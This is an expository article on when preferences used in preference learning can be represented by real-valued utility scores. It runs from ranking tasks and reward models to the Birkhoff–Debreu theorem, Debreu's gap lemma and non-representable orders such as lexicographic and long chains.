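# Latent utility functions in preference learning: when a ranking can be reduced to real-valued scores

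## Orders, scores and the task of preference learning

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses people's comparisons, rankings or choices to predict preferences they have not yet expressed. Search engines use it to order results, online shops to recommend products, and chatbot makers to train their systems towards answers that people like. The most familiar method assigns each option a hidden number, called a utility, chosen so that sorting by utility reproduces the order in the data. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where researchers had long asked which preferences numbers can represent and what those numbers then mean.

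### Preferences, orders and scores

Suppose Mira's canteen serves five lunches: curry, lasagne, soup, salad and a cheese sandwich. Her *preference relation* is the record of which lunch she weakly prefers to which, where "curry ≽ soup" means that she likes curry at least as much as soup. She strictly prefers curry to soup (curry ≻ soup) if curry ≽ soup holds and soup ≽ curry does not. She is indifferent between them (curry ~ soup) if both hold.

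This is the construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), which takes weak preference as the basic notion for convenience. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) starts from strict preference instead, and on its definitions Mira is indifferent whenever she strictly prefers neither lunch. A pair she cannot compare therefore counts as a tie, which hides any gap in her preferences. If weak preference comes first, the gap stays visible, because neither curry ≽ soup nor soup ≽ curry holds.

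A preference relation is *complete* if it has no gaps: for any two lunches, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always bring x ≽ z with them, so that someone who likes curry at least as well as soup, and soup at least as well as salad, also likes curry at least as well as salad. A relation with both properties is a *weak order*. If in addition no two distinct options tie, it is a *total order*. Let Mira's preferences be

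curry ≻ lasagne ≻ soup ~ salad ≻ sandwich.

This is a weak order but not a total one, because soup and salad tie. Depending on the field, a weak order is also called a "total preorder" or a "complete quasi-ordering". In machine learning, "ranking" tends to mean a strict total order, which doesn't allow ties like Mira's. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) define it this way in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*.

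A *utility function*, or score, is a rule u that gives each option a real number. It *represents* a preference relation if u(x) ≥ u(y) holds exactly when x ≽ y. For Mira's lunches, in the order above, the scores 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 represent her preferences. So do 100, 7, 0, 0 and −3, because any strictly increasing transformation of u represents the same preferences. A score is *ordinal* if only its order carries information and *cardinal* if its differences do too, and the definition of "represents" uses only the order. Any two real numbers are comparable, and ≥ is transitive on them, so no utility function can represent a relation that fails to compare some pair of options or that contains a cycle (a set of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first).

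### What the learner sees

A learning algorithm receives only part of the preference relation. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2010), in a conference tutorial called *Preference Learning*, divide this partial information into absolute and relative. Absolute information rates each item on its own, as liked or disliked, with one to five stars, or with a mark out of a hundred. Relative information compares items with each other, in pairs or in longer rankings.

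The fragments differ in how many pairwise preferences they contain. A full ranking of n options without ties contains n(n−1)/2, or ten for five lunches. If Mira only names her favourite, the learner gets n−1, or four. If she ticks two lunches as "liked" and leaves three blank, it gets 2 × 3 = 6, with no information about the order within either group. Learners often take rankings as pairs. For example, *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) treats each consumer's ranking as generated by an underlying utility and estimates the model from the binary choices the ranking contains.

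Much relative data comes from behaviour, which has to be interpreted as preferences. Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe Thorsten Joachims's work on search engines, which treats a click on one result as a preference for that page over nearby pages the user did not click. The resulting comparisons are plentiful but noisy, and they cover only some of the pairs. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the example of a woman choosing the temperature of her home from 16 settings, 10 to 25 degrees Celsius. The learner is given her answers for 19 of the 120 possible pairs and has to predict the rest.

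The task determines what counts as "the rest". In the introductory chapter of the handbook *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish three ranking tasks, and their terms are still used.

In *object ranking*, each option has features, such as spiciness, price and calories, and the training data are comparisons between options. The algorithm must order any set of lunches, including dishes the canteen has never served. Mira does not appear in the data because the chooser and the setting stay fixed.

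In *instance ranking*, each training lunch has a grade from an ordered scale, such as poor, fair or good, and the algorithm has to rank new lunches so that those with better grades come first. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier give the example of a reviewer who has labelled papers from "reject" to "accept" and now wants a ranking of new submissions. The usual test counts the pairs in which a lunch with a lower grade is ranked above one with a higher grade.

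*Label ranking* orders a fixed set of items according to the input. The five lunches are names without features, and the input describes the customer, the weather or the time of day. For each input, the algorithm outputs one of the 120 possible orders of the five names. Ordinary classification is the special case in which only the top name matters.

### Scoring options or comparing pairs

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier identify two general approaches to all of these tasks, learning a utility function or learning the preference relation itself, both taken from the literature on choice. This division is still current, and *DT-PBO* (2025), which covers a tree-based method for finding a person's favourite option, opens with the same two approaches.

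To learn a utility function, an algorithm can treat each comparison as a constraint, so that curry ≻ soup becomes u(curry) > u(soup), and look for a u that satisfies as many constraints as possible. Gerald Tesauro formalised this for object ranking in 1989 as "comparison training". His neural network had two identical halves, one for each state, and the training signal indicated which state was better. After training, one half alone can score a single state. The method is simpler with linear scores. If u(x) = θ·x, where x lists a lunch's features and θ is a list of weights, then u(x) > u(y) means θ·(x − y) > 0, and any algorithm that can separate two classes with a flat boundary can find θ. Label ranking needs one such function for each lunch, with the customer's description as input.

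To learn the relation, one trains a classifier directly on the comparisons. It takes two lunches and outputs which is better, or the probability that the first is better. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier judge that this makes training simpler and prediction harder, because nothing forces the classifier's answers to be consistent. The answers may be intransitive, with curry above soup, soup above salad and salad above curry. They may also change when the same two lunches are entered in the opposite order. Hüllermeier and Słowiński remove this dependence on order by running the classifier both ways and using the difference between the two outputs. They know of no comparably easy fix for intransitivity.

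An application that needs a ranking must extract one from the pairwise answers. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The common shortcut is voting, which adds up each option's pairwise probabilities and sorts the options by their totals. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz give an example with four labels, A to D. Their classifiers predict that B beats D with probability 0.9 and beats A and C with probability 0.7 each. D beats C with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.6, and A beats C with probability 0.8. The less likely winner of each pair gets the remaining probability, so A gets 0.3 against B, 0.4 against D and 0.8 against C.

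The totals are 2.3 for B, 1.5 for A, 1.4 for D and 0.8 for C, which gives B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C. Yet D beats A by 0.6 to 0.4 in their direct comparison, and the order B ≻ D ≻ A ≻ C would have agreed with all six comparisons. If the classifiers' probabilities are unbiased, voting minimises the expected sum of squared differences in rank rather than the number of contradicted pairs. The final ranking therefore depends on the method of extraction as well as on the preferences. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), which includes this pairwise method among its approaches to label ranking, also points out that the available extraction steps often yield degenerate probability distributions over rankings, even though the aim was to express uncertainty about the order.

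### Why learners so often fit a score

Benavoli and Azzimonti call the pairwise approach predominant in machine learning, but scores are still very common for practical reasons.

Scores are more compact than pairwise answers. Five numbers replace ten answers, and for a thousand lunches, a thousand numbers replace 499,500. Scores also guarantee transitivity, whereas a pairwise classifier has to learn it from examples, which Benavoli and Azzimonti note takes a lot of data. But if Mira's preferences run in a cycle, scores cannot represent the cycle. For this reason, Hüllermeier and Słowiński count the greater expressiveness of pairwise models as a possible advantage.

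A score that depends on features also applies to new options, such as a dish nobody has tasted. A pairwise classifier that uses features can handle the new dish too, but it must compare it with every other dish, whereas a score needs only one evaluation. Sorting the scores then produces a ranking with little computation and avoids the hard problem of extracting one from pairwise predictions.

The last reason is that optimisers are built to maximise a number. Reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect more reward, ordinarily takes a numerical reward as its input, which comparisons between two attempts do not directly supply. Some methods do without a numerical reward, for instance by comparing whole strategies in pairs. According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, however, recent work concentrates on an approach that Paul Christiano and colleagues started in 2017, which fits a utility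 to human comparisons and then uses it as the reward. This approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, was part of ChatGPT's training. The fitted utility is then called a *reward model*, a trained network that gives a scalar score to a language model's response.

### What "latent" means

A latent utility is an unobserved score. The learner infers it from the same choices that the score is supposed to explain. This leaves open whether such a score exists, and the literature contains two quite different answers.

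On a realist reading, the utility u is a quantity in the chooser, and her choices are evidence about it, as symptoms are evidence of a disease. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses realist wording when it refers to a utility "hidden in S's mind", where S is the person whose preferences a machine is trying to learn. It adds that the machine can never fully estimate this utility, because preferences alone do not identify it. On an as-if reading, the chooser chooses as if she were maximising u, but u is only a compact summary of her choices, not a hidden quantity.

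Economists have moved between these positions for over a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier economists mostly understood utility as an amount of pleasure and derived preference from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure that amount accurately and that social scientists should use only ordinal comparisons. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states.

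Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preference orderings and utility functions stand for something as real as electrons, and like electrons not directly observable, rather than merely re-describing behaviour. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer want economics to be only about choice behaviour. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can be about much more than its evidence. For example, archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. The evidence need not be limited to choices either, since verbal reports and physiological measurements may also bear on preferences.

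This is a good argument for realism about preferences, but a weaker one for realism about the scores. Mira's preference for curry over soup could be a fact about her mind even if the 4 and the 2 are only a way of recording it. On the as-if reading, the scores 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0, 0, −3 describe her ordinal preferences equally well because they give the same order. If there is a real quantity with meaningful differences, at least one set of scores misdescribes it, and a learner could predict all her choices and still be wrong about that quantity.

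On another view, the search for a hidden utility is misconceived. Hüllermeier and Słowiński report that practitioners of multiple criteria decision aiding, a field that helps people make complicated decisions, assume that the analyst and the decision-maker construct preferences together during the questioning, rather than uncovering preferences that already exist in the mind. Machine learning texts seldom discuss these differences. Benavoli and Azzimonti write that "we can assume that Alice has in mind a function u", an assumption that both a realist and an as-if theorist could accept and that is adequate for tasks such as predicting lunch orders.

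### Four premises

Whichever reading one prefers, fitting a score to Mira's answers takes four things for granted:

1. Completeness. She can compare any two lunches, even if only to call them equal.
2. Transitivity. Her comparisons fit together in a line and do not run in a circle.
3. The existence of a real-valued score. Completeness and transitivity secure one for five lunches, but not for every infinite set of options. The standard counterexample is a *lexicographic order*, which ranks by one criterion and consults the next only to break exact ties.
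4. The form of the score. An algorithm searches among functions of some chosen kind, for example those linear in price and spiciness, and it often assumes a rule that turns scores into choices. In the widely used *Bradley-Terry model*, the probability of choosing x over y is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, of u(x) − u(y).

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook because it is usually built into the software. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier remark that the methods they survey use linear scores mostly for algorithmic reasons, which is not evidence that people's preferences are linear.

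## When an order can be written as real numbers

Of the four premises, only the existence of a real-valued score can be settled mathematically. Every weak order on a countable set, meaning one that is finite or whose members can be listed in a sequence, has a utility function. On a larger set, a weak order has one only if some countable subset of the options meets this condition: whenever one option ranks strictly above another, a member of the subset ranks between them or ties with one of them.

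A score u represents a weak order if tied options get equal scores and u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. These two checks are enough because completeness means that any two options are either tied or strictly ranked.

### Finite sets and lists

For a finite set, an option's rank can serve as its score. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. Mira's five lunches then get 5 for curry, 4 for lasagne, 3 each for soup and salad, and 1 for the sandwich. Tied options have the same options at or below them, so they get the same score. If x ≻ y, then by transitivity every option counted in u(y) is also counted in u(x). Since x itself is counted in u(x) but not in u(y), u(x) > u(y).

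Scoring each option by counting the options ranked below it can fail when the set is infinite. If someone always prefers a shorter queue, infinitely many lengths rank below any given length, so every count is infinite. The negative of the queue's length still works as a score.

A set is *countable* if its members can be put in a numbered list, finite or infinite. The whole numbers and the fractions (the rational numbers) are countable, but the real numbers are not. A method for scoring the options in a countable set goes back to Georg Cantor's work on ordered sets in the 1890s. It goes through the list in order and places each new option among those already scored. Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, gives the textbook version, which keeps all scores between 0 and 1. The first option gets 1/2. A new option that ranks above all the earlier ones goes halfway between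 the highest score so far and 1, and one that ranks below them all goes halfway between the lowest score and 0. Any other new option gets the average of the scores of its two nearest neighbours. Ouwehand assumes a total order, which rules out ties, but a new option that ties with an earlier one can be given the same score.

Suppose Mira's canteen introduced soup, curry, the sandwich, lasagne and salad in that order, and has now added a risotto, which she ranks between lasagne and soup.

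| Dish, in order of arrival | Place among the earlier dishes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| soup | none yet | 1/2 |
| curry | above soup | 3/4 |
| sandwich | below soup | 1/4 |
| lasagne | between soup and curry | 5/8 |
| salad | level with soup | 1/2 |
| risotto | between soup and lasagne | 9/16 |

Sorting by score gives the correct order: curry, lasagne, risotto, soup and salad tied, then the sandwich. Adding the risotto didn't change any earlier score, and adding later dishes won't either, because there is always another fraction between any two different fractions. The same method works for an endless menu, because each dish gets its score after finitely many steps, and any two dishes are in the right order as soon as the later one is scored.

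If the canteen had opened with curry, curry would have scored 1/2, so the size of a score depends partly on the order in which dishes were added to the menu. The nth dish may also need a denominator of 2ⁿ, which a computer with limited precision may not be able to store exactly, although the score still exists.

Scores can also be computed by a formula, which Voorneveld and Weibull (2016) explain with a bar of chocolate in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*. Half of the bar goes on the first option in the list, half of the remainder on the second, and so on. An option's score is the total weight of chocolate on all the options ranked at or below it. If the bar weighs 64 grams, the six dishes carry 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 grams in order of arrival. The sandwich then scores 8, soup and salad 42 each, risotto 43, lasagne 47 and curry 63. Unlike insertion, this method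 can change existing scores when an option is added. Lasagne, for example, scored 46 before the risotto arrived. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006), in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, use nearly the same sum but count only the options ranked strictly below.

The number of options matters less than the number of levels, where a level is a group of tied options. The levels form a total order, so if they can be scored, each option can take the score of its level. A person who cares only whether a room is "too cold", "too hot" or "comfortable" has uncountably many temperatures to rank but only three levels, so the scores 1, 2 and 3 are enough.

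### Text is countable

The set of all finite texts written with a finite alphabet, including spaces and punctuation marks, is infinite but countable. We can list the texts by length, and alphabetically within each length. With only the letters a and b, the list begins a, b, aa, ab, ba, bb, aaa. An alphabet of k symbols has only finitely many texts of each length n, namely kⁿ, so every text has a finite position in the list.

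Any weak order on finite texts therefore has a real-valued score, whatever criteria produced it. The same is true of rankings of question-and-answer pairs because, as Aleskerov and colleagues recall, the set of pairs drawn from two countable sets is also countable. If a reward model fails to learn preferences that form a weak order on texts, the cause is not the lack of a real-valued function to represent them.

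### Larger sets: the Birkhoff–Debreu theorem

Many applications have more options than even an infinite list could include. Aleskerov and colleagues mention bundles of goods on a market and musical tones that differ in duration and pitch. The insertion procedure would leave most of these options without a score, however long it ran.

We can locate every option by comparing it with a countable sample of options. Suppose the options are temperatures and warmer is always better. Between any two different temperatures lies one that is a fraction, so the fractions below a given temperature distinguish it from all others. In general, the sample Z must be *order-dense*, meaning that whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y.

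The definition allows z to tie with x or y, or to be one of them. A stricter version would require x ≻ z ≻ y, which is what many mathematics books mean by "dense". But that version is too strict for a sample, as *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) points out, because it would exclude the natural numbers in their usual order. No natural number lies strictly between 3 and 4, although every natural number can serve as its own score.

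The main theorem on the subject is usually credited to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff, who set it out in 1948, and the economist Gérard Debreu, who did so in 1954:

*A weak order on a set X has a real-valued utility function if and only if X has a countable order-dense subset.*

If X is countable, X itself can serve as the subset, which gives the earlier result. The lexicographic order on the plane has no countable order-dense subset, so no real-valued score can represent it.

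**From a sample to a score.** Let Z be countable and order-dense, and list its members as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Write z ≼ x for x ≽ z, and z ≺ x for x ≻ z. Define

u(x) = (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with zₙ ≼ x) + (the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with zₙ ≺ x).

Each sum is at most 1, so u(x) is a real number between 0 and 2. A sampled option zₙ adds nothing to the scores of options ranked below it, 2⁻ⁿ to the scores of those tied with it, and twice 2⁻ⁿ to the scores of those ranked above it.

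If x ~ y, the same members of Z lie below x as below y, and the same members tie with them, so u(x) = u(y). Now suppose x ≻ y. By transitivity, every term in y's sums also appears in x's, so u(x) is at least u(y), and it remains to find one extra term. Order density supplies some zₖ with x ≽ zₖ ≽ y. There are two cases:

- If zₖ ≻ y, then zₖ ≼ x holds but zₖ ≼ y does not. The term 2⁻ᵏ appears in the first sum for x and not in the first sum for y.
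- If zₖ ~ y, then zₖ ≺ x holds but zₖ ≺ y does not. The term 2⁻ᵏ appears in the second sum for x and not in the second sum for y.

Either way u(x) ≥ u(y) + 2⁻ᵏ, so u(x) > u(y).

One sum is not enough when, for example, the menu is a curry and a sandwich and the curry is preferred. The sandwich alone is an order-dense set, since curry ≽ sandwich ≽ sandwich. The first sum gives both lunches 1/2, and only the second separates them, by adding another 1/2 to the curry. Voorneveld and Weibull need only one sum because they start from a stricter condition on the sample, due to Jean-Yves Jaffray. Whenever x ≻ y, the sample must contain two options d and d′ with x ≽ d ≻ d′ ≽ y. A countable sample of this kind exists exactly when a utility function does, so the two conditions hold for the same preferences.

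Suppose that some u represents the weak order. For each pair of fractions r < s, we pick one option whose score lies strictly between r and s, if there is one. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, so the picked options form a countable set C.

Take any x ≻ y. If some option w lies strictly between them, then u(x) > u(w) > u(y), and there are fractions r and s with

u(y) < r < u(w) < s < u(x).

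The option picked for r and s also lies strictly between x and y, so C contains what order density requires.

The remaining case is a *jump*, where x ≻ y and no option lies strictly between them. C may then contain no option tied with x or y, so we add the ends of every jump to C, using one option to represent each group of ties. C stays countable because there are only countably many jumps. No option has a utility strictly between u(y) and u(x), so the intervals from different jumps do not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so each jump can be matched to a different one, and the rational numbers are countable. The enlarged set is therefore countable and order-dense, which completes the proof.

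This half of the proof also gives a quick test. An order with uncountably many jumps cannot have a real-valued score.

### Continuous preferences

The score in the proof can have jumps. Suppose the options are temperatures, warmer is preferred, and Z is the set of fractions. The score then jumps upwards at every fraction, although the temperature itself would be a smooth score. In preference learning, we usually want a *continuous* score, one that changes only a little when the option changes a little. For example, the linear scores described earlier are continuous in the features of a lunch.

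A continuous score can represent only a continuous preference. A preference is continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every option close enough to x is still better than y, and every option close enough to y is still worse than x. Any score u that represents the preference has u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y, and if u is continuous, a small enough change to either option preserves that inequality.

Some preferences can be represented by a real-valued score but not by a continuous one. Suppose Mira prefers every lunch costing five pounds or less to every lunch costing more, and otherwise prefers spicier lunches, rated from 0 to 10. Her score can be the spiciness, plus 11 if the lunch is within budget. A five-pound curry of spiciness 8 beats a four-pound soup of spiciness 1, but any increase in the curry's price, however small, puts it below the soup.

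Mathematicians describe closeness in general with a *topology*, which specifies which sets of options are open. An open set contains, along with each of its members, everything sufficiently close to that member. A preference is continuous if, for every option y, the set of options better than y and the set of options worse than y are both open. Debreu's 1954 article gives two conditions on the topology, each of which guarantees that every continuous weak order has a continuous score.

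- *The space is connected and separable.* Connected means that nobody can split it into two non-empty open sets with no member in common. Separable means that it has a countable subset with a member in every non-empty open set.
- *The space is second countable.* This means that there is a countable list of basic open sets from which one can form every other open set by taking unions.

The plane meets both conditions. It is connected, the points with rational coordinates form the countable subset, and the discs with rational radii around those points can serve as the basic open sets. These conditions guarantee only that the score is continuous, not that it is a sum of separate scores for each criterion. Debreu proved another theorem for such sums in 1960.

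Later writers also credit Samuel Eilenberg, who published on ordered topological spaces in 1941, and call these results the Eilenberg–Debreu theorems. Suppes (1955), in a review of *Decision Processes*, the volume that contained Debreu's article, described the conditions as sufficient. They are not necessary. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* gives the example of the real numbers in their usual order with the discrete topology, where every set is open. This space is neither connected nor second countable, but each number can be its own score, and this scoring function is continuous because every function on a discrete space is.

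For a connected and separable space, the existence of some score follows quickly from the Birkhoff–Debreu theorem. Let x ≻ y. The options better than y and the options worse than x form two nonempty open sets. Together they cover the whole space, because any option that is not better than y is worse than x. Since the space is connected, the two sets must overlap. The overlap consists of the options strictly between x and y, and since it is open, it contains a member of the countable dense subset, which is therefore order-dense.

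A weak order that is continuous in a separable topology may still have no real-valued score. *Continuity of Preference Relations for Separable Topologies* (Wakker, 1988) shows that a weak order is continuous in some separable topology exactly when each option can be given a real number and a tie-breaker, 0 or 1, that matters only when the numbers are equal. Wakker's construction uses the tie-breaker 1 only where another option has the same number and the tie-breaker 0. If both tie-breakers occur at only countably many numbers, a single real-valued score can replace the number and tie-breaker. To build it, one cuts the number line at each such number, inserts a piece of length 1/2 at the first cut, 1/4 at the second, and so on, and places options with tie-breaker 0 at the lower end of the piece and options with tie-breaker 1 at the upper end. The inserted lengths add up to at most 1, so all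 the scores stay finite. If both tie-breakers occur at uncountably many numbers, no real-valued score exists.

This also explains why second countability works. If two levels share a number, the options worse than the upper level form an open set that contains the lower level. Some basic open set therefore contains an option from the lower level and nothing as good as the upper one. This basic open set is different for each shared number. Since there are only countably many basic open sets, only countably many numbers can be shared.

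### Debreu's error and the gap lemma

These arguments produce a score, but not yet a continuous one. The last step adjusts the scale so that the score jumps only where the order does. Debreu's original proof contained an error, which he corrected ten years later.

Let S be the set of all scores in use. Debreu calls a stretch of the number line a *gap* of S if it contains no member of S, cannot be extended without including one, and has members of S on both sides. Suppose first that S consists of the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, endpoints included. The gap between 1 and 2 is open because both of those numbers are in S. It does no harm, because no option ranks between those that score 1 and 2.

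Now suppose no option scores 1, so that S contains every number from 0 up to 1 but not 1 itself. An option that scores 2 then has no immediate neighbour below it, because the options below it get better and better, with scores that approach 1 but never reach it. The scores jump to 2 even though the preference order has no gap there. In this example, subtracting 1 from every score of 2 or more removes the jump.

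With infinitely many gaps, the same repair can fail to preserve the order. Start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and delete the middle third, including its endpoints. Do the same to each remaining piece, and continue forever. The deleted pieces have a total length of 1, but uncountably many numbers remain. Moving each of these down by the total length of the gaps below it sends them all to 0.

In his *gap lemma* of 1964, Debreu proved that for every set S of real numbers there is a strictly increasing real-valued function g on S such that all the gaps of g(S) are open. If S is the set of scores u(x), replacing u(x) by g(u(x)) keeps the order and makes the score continuous in every topology in which the preference is continuous. Debreu's proof takes four pages, and Ouwehand notes that standard textbooks leave it out.

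Ouwehand's own proof reuses the insertion procedure, applying it to a countable order-dense subset Z of S that includes both ends of every jump. Then g(s) is defined as the least upper bound of the scores given to members of Z at or below s.

Suppose Z is divided into a lower part A and an upper part B, and that A has no highest member or B has no lowest one. Because the procedure uses averages, no empty interval can separate the scores of A from those of B. If there were such an interval, of width w, the procedure would eventually place a member of A and a member of B whose scores were each less than w from it. Since A has no highest member or B has no lowest one, a new member would later arrive between the highest member of A and the lowest member of B placed so far. Its score would be the average of theirs, which lies inside the supposedly empty interval, a contradiction.

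So an interval can remain only where A has a highest member and B has a lowest, which makes the gap open. If the procedure allowed any fraction between the neighbours instead of their average, the scores would still preserve the order, but this argument would fail.

Herden and Mehta (1996), in *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, proved that the lemma and the theorem whose proof it repaired can each be derived from the other.

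Half of continuity is enough for finding a best option. Voorneveld and Weibull require only that the options worse than any given y form an open set, a property called *upper semi-continuity*. They extend the chocolate score beyond the sample by giving each option the lowest score that the sampled options at or above it allow. This score is upper semi-continuous whenever the preference is.

They then show that a best option exists if the set is *compact*, which means that any collection of open sets that covers it has a finite subcollection that also covers it. Closed and bounded regions of the plane are compact. Suppose there were no best option. Every option would be worse than some option y. For each y, the options worse than y form an open set, and these open sets would together cover the whole set, so finitely many of them would also cover it. But the best of those finitely many y's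 is not worse than any of them, so none of these sets contains it, which is a contradiction.

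## Total orders that no real-valued score can represent

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) found the mistaken assumption that they do in finance textbooks, including one by Eugene Fama and Merton Miller. The best-known counterexample is the lexicographic order, and a direct proof, without the Birkhoff–Debreu theorem, shows why real-valued scores cannot represent it.

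### One criterion first, another for ties

Tom always prefers the spicier of two curries. If they are equally spicy, he prefers the larger portion. Spiciness r and portion size s can each be any real number from 0 to 10, so each curry is a pair (r, s). Tom prefers (7.01, 1) to (7, 10) because the first curry is slightly spicier.

Tom's preferences are complete and transitive, and no two different curries tie. Suppose that some utility function u represents them. For each level of spiciness r, take two curries, one with a portion of size 1 and one with a portion of size 2. Tom prefers the larger, so u(r, 1) < u(r, 2). Let I(r) be the interval between these two scores.

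Tom prefers every curry at a hotter level r′ > r to every curry at r, so u(r, 2) < u(r′, 1) and I(r) lies entirely below I(r′). Each interval contains a rational number, and because the intervals do not overlap, each level of spiciness gets a different one. But there are uncountably many levels of spiciness and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

The proof is essentially Debreu's, from 1954. It assumes only that u represents Tom's preferences, so it also rules out discontinuous or otherwise strange scores. It works even if the canteen serves only small and large portions, because the two curries at each level of spiciness then form a jump, and an order with uncountably many jumps has no real-valued score.

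The order of the criteria matters. If Tom compared portion size (small or large) first and spiciness second, his score could be the spiciness, plus 11 if the portion is large. Giarlotta (2005), in *The representability number of a chain*, gives the general rule for cases where the options include every combination of the criteria's values. With finitely many criteria, a score exists exactly when every criterion except the last takes only countably many values and the last has a score of its own. An infinite sequence of criteria also has a score if each takes only countably many values. Tom's actual rule has no score because spiciness, his first criterion, varies continuously and portion size still makes a difference at every level of spiciness.

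Some less eccentric rules also have no real-valued score, for the same reason. Suppose a parent ranks gifts of money to two children by the total and, when two totals are equal, prefers the more equal split. For each total, an equal split must score higher than an unequal one, so each total needs its own interval of scores, and there are uncountably many totals if money is perfectly divisible. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) extends Debreu's argument to rules of this kind, in which both criteria depend on both quantities. Another of Banerjee's examples is a car buyer who values a mix of safety and mileage and uses mileage to break ties.

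Debreu's theorem on continuous preferences does not apply to Tom because his preferences are not continuous. A small curry any amount hotter than 7 beats a large one at exactly 7, but the large one wins when both are exactly 7. Varma points out that preferences over amounts of a single good may also have no real-valued score. The points of a line can be paired one to one with the points of a plane, so someone could in principle rank amounts of one good in the order that Tom ranks the paired curries. Such a preference would look senseless, but it would be complete and transitive.

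### Orders that are too long

An order can also be too long to represent with real-valued scores. The *ordinals* begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The next ordinal, ω, is above all of these, and it is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. After each endless run comes another ordinal, above the whole run. The ordinals are *well-ordered*, which means that every non-empty set of them has a lowest member.

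The set of all ordinals with only countably many ordinals below them, written ω₁, is uncountable. If it were countable, the first ordinal above all its members would also have only countably many ordinals below it. That ordinal would then belong to the set and be above itself, which is impossible.

Suppose a preference ranks some options in the order of ω₁, with higher ordinals better. Each ordinal α and its successor α + 1 form a jump, so there are again uncountably many jumps, and no real-valued score can represent the preference. A strictly increasing sequence of real numbers can therefore have only countably many steps, however small they are.

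A total order can lack a real-valued score even when it has no jumps. One example is the *long line*, which fills the space between each ordinal in ω₁ and its successor with a copy of the numbers between 0 and 1. *On Non Representable Preferences* (Arias de Reyna, Estevez Toranzo and Herves Beloso, 1993) shows that the stretch from 0 to any later point on this line has the same order as the ordinary interval from 0 to 1. Every such stretch therefore does have a score.

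Call a preference *countably bounded* if some countable set of options is such that every option lies between two of its members or ties with one. Every preference with a real-valued score is countably bounded, because we can choose countably many options whose scores reach or approach the supremum and infimum of all the scores. The long line is not countably bounded, so no real-valued score can represent it. Any countable set of its points has only countably many ordinals below its members, so some ordinal in ω₁ lies above them all.

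Tom's preferences, by contrast, are countably bounded, since every curry lies between the mildest, smallest one and the hottest, largest one. Real-valued scores can't represent his order because it also ranks curries by size at every level of spiciness, not because the order is too long.

### The classification of 2002

In *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference* (2002), Beardon, Candeal, Herden, Induráin and Mehta proved that a total order, or *chain*, has no real-valued score exactly when it belongs to at least one of four classes, which they call long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin chains. The result also covers weak orders, since one can apply it to the order of their levels.

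Giarlotta's definitions explain the names:

- A long chain contains a copy of ω₁, either the right way up or upside down.
- A planar chain contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no score. Tom's preferences are planar.
- An Aronszajn chain is uncountable but not long, and none of its uncountable parts has a score. It cannot have a score itself, since the whole chain is one of its uncountable parts. Aronszajn-like chains take their name from these.
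- A Souslin line has no uncountable collection of separate open intervals, yet no countable set of its members reaches into every open interval.

The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that Souslin lines exist. Giarlotta restates the theorem with only three obstructions: being long, containing a part of the lexicographic plane that has no score, and containing an Aronszajn chain. A Souslin line is never long, so it must contain one of the other two.

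A total order can have only countably many jumps and still have no real-valued score. *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory* (2024) uses such an order, an Aronszajn chain, as a counterexample in the theory of semi-continuous scores. It is hard to imagine a person whose preferences form an Aronszajn chain. Planar chains are more plausible, because people can state and follow a rule that ranks options by one attribute and breaks ties by another.

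### Continuous preferences without a score

Tom's preferences are discontinuous, but continuous preferences can also lack a utility function, depending on the space of options. Arias de Reyna and colleagues consider metric spaces, where any two options have a distance between them. They prove that if such a space is not separable, it has a continuous preference with no utility function.

One non-separable space consists of plans that assign a consumption level between 0 and 1 to each of infinitely many years. Let the distance between two plans be the smallest number that no yearly gap between them exceeds. Uncountably many plans use only the levels 0 and 1, and any two of these are 1 apart, so no countable set of plans can come close to them all.

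The proof assigns each point of the space a height on the long line. A non-separable metric space contains uncountably many points that are all at least some fixed distance apart. Choose a different one of these points for each ordinal α in ω₁, and draw a ball around it, small enough that the balls do not touch. Every point outside the balls has height 0. Inside the ball for α, the height rises continuously from 0 at the edge to α at the centre. This is possible because the stretch of the long line from 0 to α has the same order as an ordinary interval.

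Suppose a person prefers greater height, and height changes continuously from place to place, so the preference is continuous. Suppose also that the scale of heights extends so far beyond the real numbers that, for any countable set of options, some peak is higher than all of them. The preference is then not countably bounded, so no real-valued score can represent it.

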